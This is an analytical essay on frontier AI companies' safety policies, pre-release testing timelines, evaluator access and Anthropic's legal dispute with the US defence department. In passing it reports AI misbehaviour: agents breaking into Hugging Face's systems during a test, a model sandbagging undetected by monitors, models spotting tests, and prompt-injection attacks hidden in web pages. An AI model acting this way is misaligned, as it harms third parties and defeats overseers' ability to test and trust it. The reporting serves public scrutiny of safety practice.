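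All three accept that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, but they disagree about how much good it did before anyone had to carry it out. If Anthropic was never going to pause, Williams and Freund have reason to prefer an honest statement. But a company that expects to be held to a promise may prepare differently, even if it would eventually break that promise. Anthropic's own account partly supports Mowshowitz on this point. The company says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological misuse, because it treated them as a requirement for launching new models. The new Roadmap is supposed to exert the same pressure without that requirement.

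Later events have not confirmed Mowshowitz's worst fear. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, so it was evidently still able to wait. However, Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, so this does not show how it would behave if a written rule required a longer delay.

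### Four revisions in less than five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Any company is free to do that, so the sentence creates no new obligation. Version 3.2 improved oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

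Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams of experts to cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers only models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. It lowered the required scale of harm to a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19. But a model that gave experts a great deal of help without replacing a specialist could have met the February threshold and would not meet the new one.

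The threshold for automated AI research proved even harder to define. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend points to further acceleration. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, and a developer would need a gain of roughly 81-fold in one year to double the speed of progress.

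Anthropic added in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress remained steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It argued that something else must then be slowing research down, and that the two effects might continue to cancel out. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If METR was comparing actual progress with progress without AI tools, even a full doubling would not by itself cross the threshold under the July wording.

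The Roadmap has produced clearer results, though under easier conditions. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had succeeded ahead of the January 2027 deadline. It tested an automated system on eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of filters. The system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the human competitors took weeks or months. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and it did not have to hold back a product to succeed.

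The Roadmap's next test may be harder. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development and the release of dangerous models.

### Rules about rivals at other companies

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a company can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards.

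In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. The immediate cause was an accident rather than a rival's launch. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pressure from an accident can lead a company to make its rules stricter, whereas escape clauses only allow it to weaken them.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach a year before Anthropic. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did. Under its own framework from the same month, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet that threshold if a rival's model already offered the same help, so Meta could continue developing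 it without invoking an exception. xAI never firmly promised to stop development, so it has less need for an exception than the others.

All five companies had therefore left themselves a way to continue if their rivals did, though using it would be more visible at some companies than at others. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements, while Meta could simply conclude that a model had not reached the threshold.

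Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that a third-party review had found the leading companies "quietly" backing away from some of their safety protocols. Anthropic announced version 3.0 and explained it at length, so "quietly" does not fit that change, but it fits some of the earlier ones better. Anthropic put both the 2024 escape clause and the narrower 2025 security standard in footnotes, although it did include the security standard in its list of changes.

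### Whether a rewritten promise has failed

Anthropic kept part of its original promise by applying the ASL-3 safeguards when it could not rule out that its models had become dangerous in biology. It describes the cost as reasonable, so it was under moderate pressure when it kept this part. It withdrew its promise to pause before that promise was put to a comparable test.

Anthropic's promise to pause failed, even though the company did not break it. People valued the promise because it was supposed to apply even if rivals went ahead, and Anthropic dropped it because it expected them to go ahead. The company deserves credit for doing this openly, which let its staff, customers and critics see what had changed and respond. But if announcing a change were enough to excuse it, a company could escape any promise by publishing a new version whenever the old one became inconvenient.

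A promise that a company can revise at will still has some force, because revising it can lose the company trust and staff. In the earlier example of a crisis, a company gained 14 by breaking its promise. If the losses from an open revision came to 5, the company would still come out ahead by revising. If it stood to gain only 3, it would keep its word. Publicity, a demanding board and employees who are prepared to leave all increase the losses. Anthropic's board must approve every change after consulting the trust, but outsiders may have no time to object.

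The law could further discourage Anthropic from departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. Calvin complains that the compliance framework contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company.

Amodei made something like a new promise in his November essay. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He named no threshold or test, so outsiders could not tell whether that point had come. GovAI suggests more modest commitments that are easier to check. Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget to its safety goals, or require the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain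 capability. A company could keep such promises and still compete, so it would have less reason to rewrite them when a rival pulled ahead.

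## Safety testing when a launch date is near

A company can also weaken a safety programme by giving testers less time, even if its rules stay the same. The White House commitments called for red-teaming but set no minimum length, so a developer could claim to have kept its promise whether it tested for three days or three months.

### How a late model squeezes the schedule

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 18 weeks after training ends. It spends the first week setting up test versions and giving external evaluators access. For the next 12 weeks, staff and the external evaluators measure the model's dangerous capabilities and try to get round its safeguards. Engineers then have three weeks to fix the flaws and retest the model. In the last two weeks, the developer writes the system card and decides whether to release the model.

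If training ends 11 weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, only seven of the planned 18 weeks remain. The other steps still take six weeks, so the search for flaws shrinks from 12 weeks to one. A delay that cuts the whole schedule by 61% therefore cuts the time for finding flaws by 92%.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes pre-release testing as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. A developer short of time could protect the search for flaws by cutting the fixes and retesting. But a filter that blocks one jailbreak may let a slightly different one through, and nobody will know unless the testers try again. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) divides the work into two stages. Companies first assess what a model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate. They cannot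 finish the second stage until they have built the safeguards, so it tends to fall just before the launch.

Bad news is less welcome close to a launch. A tester who finds a serious flaw early gives the engineers a problem to solve. If the same flaw turns up three days before the launch date, the tester is in effect asking executives to call off a launch they may already have announced.

### The chance of missing a flaw

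Suppose the model has one serious flaw, which a team of testers would take four weeks to find on average. Assume also that, until they find it, their chance of finding it is the same each day. The chance that they still have not found it after t weeks is then e^(−t/4), where e is about 2.718.

| Weeks of searching | Chance that one team misses the flaw | Chance that three independent teams miss it |
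|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 37% | 5% |
| 12 | 5% | 0.01% |

Testing for one week instead of twelve raises the chance of missing the flaw from 5% to 78%. If the model has ten independent flaws of this kind, even twelve weeks of testing has a 40% chance of missing at least one.

The calculation assumes that the flaw is present from the start and that testers recognise it when they see it. Real testing is also less regular. Teams often find the easy flaws in the first few days, so a short test is more likely to find those flaws than the table suggests, and less likely to find the difficult ones. Teams may also spend much of the first week getting their tools to work.

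More testers can make up for lost time only if they search in different ways. Twelve independent teams could do in one week what one team does in twelve, but twelve teams with the same list of known jailbreaks would mostly repeat one another's work. Automation has a similar limit. A program that searches ten times as fast as the human team but can recognise only 70% of possible flaws might have a 36% chance of missing a flaw in one week. That is much lower than the human team's chance, but it would never fall below 30%, however long the program ran.

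Developers can also start early by testing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is complete. This is sensible as long as they also test the final version properly. Suppose a model has a flaw, and there is a one-in-four chance that the last stage of training introduced it. If twelve weeks of testing on the final model would have a 5% chance of missing the flaw, spending eleven of those weeks on a checkpoint instead raises that chance to 23%. The company could still truthfully report twelve weeks of testing.

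### One week for GPT-4o and days for o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, three people told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet the launch date by rushing through a new protocol for detecting catastrophic risks. According to the report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

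A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests lasted a single week but considered this enough time to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged to the *Post* that the launch had been stressful, as Windows Central also reported, but denied that the company had cut corners. The disagreement was therefore over whether a week was adequate, and outsiders had little basis for judging this because the protocol was new and OpenAI had not yet published the results.

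A White House spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, said President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. The administration did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise.

In April 2025, eight people, some of them OpenAI employees and others outside testers, told the *Financial Times* that they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, whereas testers of the new o3 model had only days. One person testing o3 at the time called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts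 safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited its greater use of automated tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation may well explain part of the reduction. But to search as thoroughly in one week as in six months, OpenAI's testers would have had to work about 26 times as fast on every kind of flaw, including those that only a specialist would recognise. Comparing with GPT-4 also makes the reduction look unusually large, because OpenAI faced much weaker competition when it was preparing that model.

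The sources also complained about what OpenAI had tested. The company had committed to training special versions of its models on biological data to measure how much they could help a determined attacker. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. If the account is right, more time alone would not have fixed the problem, because the most informative test was not in the plan.

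A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical. If so, testing the checkpoints carried little risk, but only someone who tested both versions could confirm this.

### System cards that came after the launch

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024, almost three months after it launched GPT-4o. Under the rules printed in the card, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after it had added safeguards. Customers were therefore using GPT-4o before outsiders could read the evidence that it met this condition.

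In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one about three weeks later. The company described the March version as experimental and said documentation would come with general release. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. The delay was consistent with that promise only if an experimental model that anyone could try did not count as a public release. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

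Until a company publishes its model card, outsiders cannot tell whether it finished its safety tests before the launch and delayed only the paperwork, or was still testing afterwards. A late card does not prove that the tests were short or late, because the staff who write it may have had more urgent work.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September 2026, and revised it three times before the end of the month. It corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings, removed a chart that it considered confusing, and explained more fully why an absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable. A public list records these changes. The corrections suggest that a card can be published on time without being quite finished, but not that OpenAI should have withheld Astra.

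### The time and access that evaluators had in 2026

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days, according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. Several evaluators have adopted a standard called AEF-1, which notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. In the earlier example, a search lasting 20 business days would miss the flaw 37% of the time, compared with 82% for a four-day search.

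SecureBio's experience was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expected the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator that refuses a short deadline may get no access.

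The version of the model that testers receive matters as much as the time they have. In its published principles, SecureBio asks for one version as close as possible to the one customers will use, to test the safeguards, and another without filters or refusal training, to test the model's underlying abilities. Most outside testers work through an API, which lets them send prompts and read the answers but not examine or alter the model itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that testers cannot detect some serious risks this way. It supports draft European rules that would let regulators inspect model weights and have the same access as a company's own employees.

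Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, tested a checkpoint of Astra with the model's safeguards switched on. The company used 1,810 attacks that hide hostile instructions in material an AI agent might read, such as a web page. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists such attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker with more than 15 attempts would presumably succeed more often.

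Anthropic has divided its outside evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This requirement could undermine SecureBio's own principle that developers may not remove unfavourable findings, because Anthropic could block the whole report instead. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports, though it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models.

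Before that, METR had worked under stricter terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had about eleven weeks, far longer than SecureBio had with Astra, but it was studying the company as a whole and no launch depended on its findings. According to METR's summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow AI progress. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

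Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR discloses that it uses AI companies' products without paying the full cost and shares a research centre with some of their staff, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, which also places evaluators inside Anthropic, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules might exclude many of the people who understand the models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive told *Business Insider* it already struggles to hire enough researchers.

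Government testers depend on the companies' consent as well. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Two years later, the British institute warned policymakers that monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

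Less is public about how much time evaluators get at Google, Meta and xAI. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google combines automated tests of its Gemini models with attacks by specialist human teams. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a risk assessment that METR carried out in 2026. xAI did not, but in September it joined the other large developers in promising the White House that it would work with an external auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

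### Shorter tests and worse tests

A short safety test can be effective. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, for example, outdid human competitors in a fraction of the time. But it had a narrow task and a clear measure of success, which a search for unknown dangers lacks.

Long testing can also overlook dangerous behaviour if the tests are poorly designed. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests based on single prompts may miss how a model behaves in real use. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it after a user rephrases it several times in a long conversation, and a year of single-prompt tests could fail to find this.

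Testers may also fail to get the model to show what it can do. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid detection, it got so little out of the model that it had limited confidence in the result. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its testing process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable one.

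Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test when instructed to, without being caught even by monitors designed to detect this. The setting was artificial, and Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's other tests. Still, testers may not recognise a flaw that a model can hide, even when they see it, and extra weeks of testing help little with that. OpenAI now also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs automated agents that look for misbehaviour.

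Tests are still informative despite these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### From a test result to a delay

A good safety test doesn't protect anyone if the company can ignore the result. The evaluators described here can refuse to take part or, if their contract allows it, publish a warning, but they cannot stop a launch. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced its own alignment tests, which a model such as Astra must pass before employees can use it as a coding agent. The company therefore makes one decision before it has promised the model to customers, when stopping is easier.

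Meta has announced that its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board's influence will depend on whether it reviews a model before launch and whether a negative finding can hold the model back.

Companies sometimes delay releases for safety testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it could have sold it much earlier, and in September 2026 it shelved another release after internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in the same month that Meta had postponed its Muse product by several months for further safety tests and security reviews, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

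If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta gave up several months of sales in a fast-moving market. But it also had commercial reasons to wait. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* makes clear that the product was a personal AI agent, and customers would quickly abandon an agent that mishandled their messages or money. Zuckerberg made the claim while arguing that companies could be trusted to set their own pace, and he gave no test results or original launch date that outsiders could use to check it. He did not say that any rule had required the delay, so the delay shows that Meta was willing to wait for a safer product, but not that it would follow its safety framework when it wanted to launch.

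## When the government is a customer and rejects a company's limits

A developer can delay its own product without anyone's agreement, but a usage restriction works only if the customer accepts it, and a government may be powerful enough to punish the company for insisting on one. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because two lawsuits have made many of the emails and sworn statements public.

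### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

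These limits were purely contractual, as Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned if an official had broken them. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

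In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, a compromise with Anthropic would have been an exception to his order.

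Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, throughout the winter. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

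Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day of the meeting but did not give way on the two restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The following day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, but they did not reach a deal.

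### Two statutes and two courts

Governments worry about supply chains because a hostile supplier could hide a flaw in equipment and exploit it later. Congress has given the department more than one power to exclude such suppliers, and the wording differs.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
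| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | A person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

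Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington case concerned only the designation under Section 4713. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes that power as rarely used.

Lin suspended all three measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims in August. She held that Section 3252 applies to covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires officials to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record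 showed that they had.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his four-page assessment as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national defence, and a day after it, Michael was still trying to agree on a contract.

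The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the ultimatum.

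Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September decision, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The department and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The judges concluded that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter a future model to block uses the department considered necessary and permitted.

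Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in Section 4713 must imply malice, as the words around it do. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because they found that Hegseth had acted over the refused contract term, not over Anthropic's public views. They also considered the process fair. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority excused the lack of advance notice because war was approaching, and noted that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards.

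Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had seen no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Her observation would count against the designation only if the statute required malice. Whether it did was the main disagreement between Anthropic and the majority about the statute's meaning.

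The difference in wording largely explains why only one of the two designations from this dispute survived. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. But the wording cannot explain why they disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government would not have taken these measures without Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found no causal connection between the criticism and the designation. They were judging different legal acts, but Hegseth signed both on the same day after the same negotiations, so his motives seem unlikely to have differed much.

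On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Such petitions usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

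Until it does, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Why the department objects to a supplier's veto

Elected officials and the commanders who answer to them decide how the United States fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts. A company's executives have no such mandate. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful use because it considers the law inadequate, another supplier could forbid the military to use its product to defend an ally the supplier dislikes, and voters could not remove either company's executives. On this view, the department should reject the restriction even if it agrees with the policy behind it. NTD's *Federal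 Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

A restriction that looks clear in a contract may also be unclear in battle. Suppose an enemy sends 200 drones towards a ship, and the crew uses an AI model to coordinate its defence. The system can stop most of the drones only if it fires without waiting for approval. Nobody is aboard the drones, but falling wreckage could kill people on a nearby boat. The commander has only seconds to act, too little time to ask a lawyer whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If his account is accurate, a company would have been deciding whether a military operation could go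 ahead.

The department also needs software that works when it is most needed. An AI model is hard to inspect, and its developer can train the next version to refuse tasks the last one performed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already found that Claude refused some of its requests. In the Washington court, the government's lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate its software in future. A commander who fears this may avoid using the model even if it never fails.

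This concern extends to contractors, because a missile manufacturer that builds its software with Claude would bring Anthropic's rules into the department's supply chain. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of vital AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

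The argument about democratic authority is strong, but it chiefly supports the department's right to choose another supplier, which Anthropic did not contest. To justify also excluding the company from other firms' military work, the government needs to show a risk that Anthropic would manipulate its models, and the evidence for that is weaker. The government first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation. It stopped relying on this claim after Anthropic's staff swore that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. But the department tests every new version before using it and decides when to install it. Tests can miss a well-hidden change, but that risk applies to any developer's models.

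### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave different reasons for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable to choose human targets, given how grave a mistake would be. This is a judgment about the product, and Anthropic is well placed to make it because it trained and tested the model. Similarly, a manufacturer can warn the air force not to fly its aircraft above a certain speed without trying to run the air force. The comparison is imperfect because the air force can measure an aircraft's limits itself and may decide to exceed them in an emergency.

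The limit on surveillance rests on a political judgment. Anthropic told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies can often buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. An analyst might need weeks to piece together one person's movements, friends and political activities from these records, but an AI model could do it for millions of people. Much of this might be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. A defender of the department would answer that Congress should fix the law, but Anthropic held that it did not have to supply the tool in the meantime.

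The company also denied that it had tried to control operations. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The department disputed this, complaining that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop that use and told the department before the designation that it had no objection. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

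In Anthropic's view, the government could simply have ended the contract if it disliked these terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the Washington ruling could reach beyond AI, since almost any supplier can withhold or change its service. For example, the firm asks whether a cloud provider's threat to suspend the government's account for non-payment would now count as a supply chain risk.

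### How far the limits held and what they cost

Anthropic kept both restrictions after Hegseth had told it exactly what he would do if it refused. It could have avoided the threatened loss by signing, so in this case its commitment held under severe pressure. Hegseth also never used the Defense Production Act to override the restrictions and take Claude without them.

Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for the department, so only the limits it cared about most remained after the negotiations. Michael's account of the December meeting suggests that Anthropic might have granted exceptions even to those. Nobody knows whether the contract he called "very close" on 4 March would have weakened them. It is also unproven whether the limits can restrain an unwilling customer, since Anthropic could not monitor the department's use of Claude.

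The two sides still disagree about how much Anthropic restricted. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael claimed that Anthropic's terms also forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits in Lin's account, which neither side disputed in her court. Michael may have had other Anthropic terms in mind, or he may have read the ban on autonomous warfare broadly.

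Anthropic's immediate loss was an agreement worth at most $200 million, but the designations put far more revenue at risk. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Mondaq reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, removed Anthropic from its main list of suppliers.

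These estimates come from Anthropic, which needed to show the court that it had suffered serious harm. Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage, so nobody can observe what the full set of measures would have cost. The government cited reports that Anthropic grew rapidly from April to June as evidence that its reputation had not suffered, but the injunction was already in force by then.

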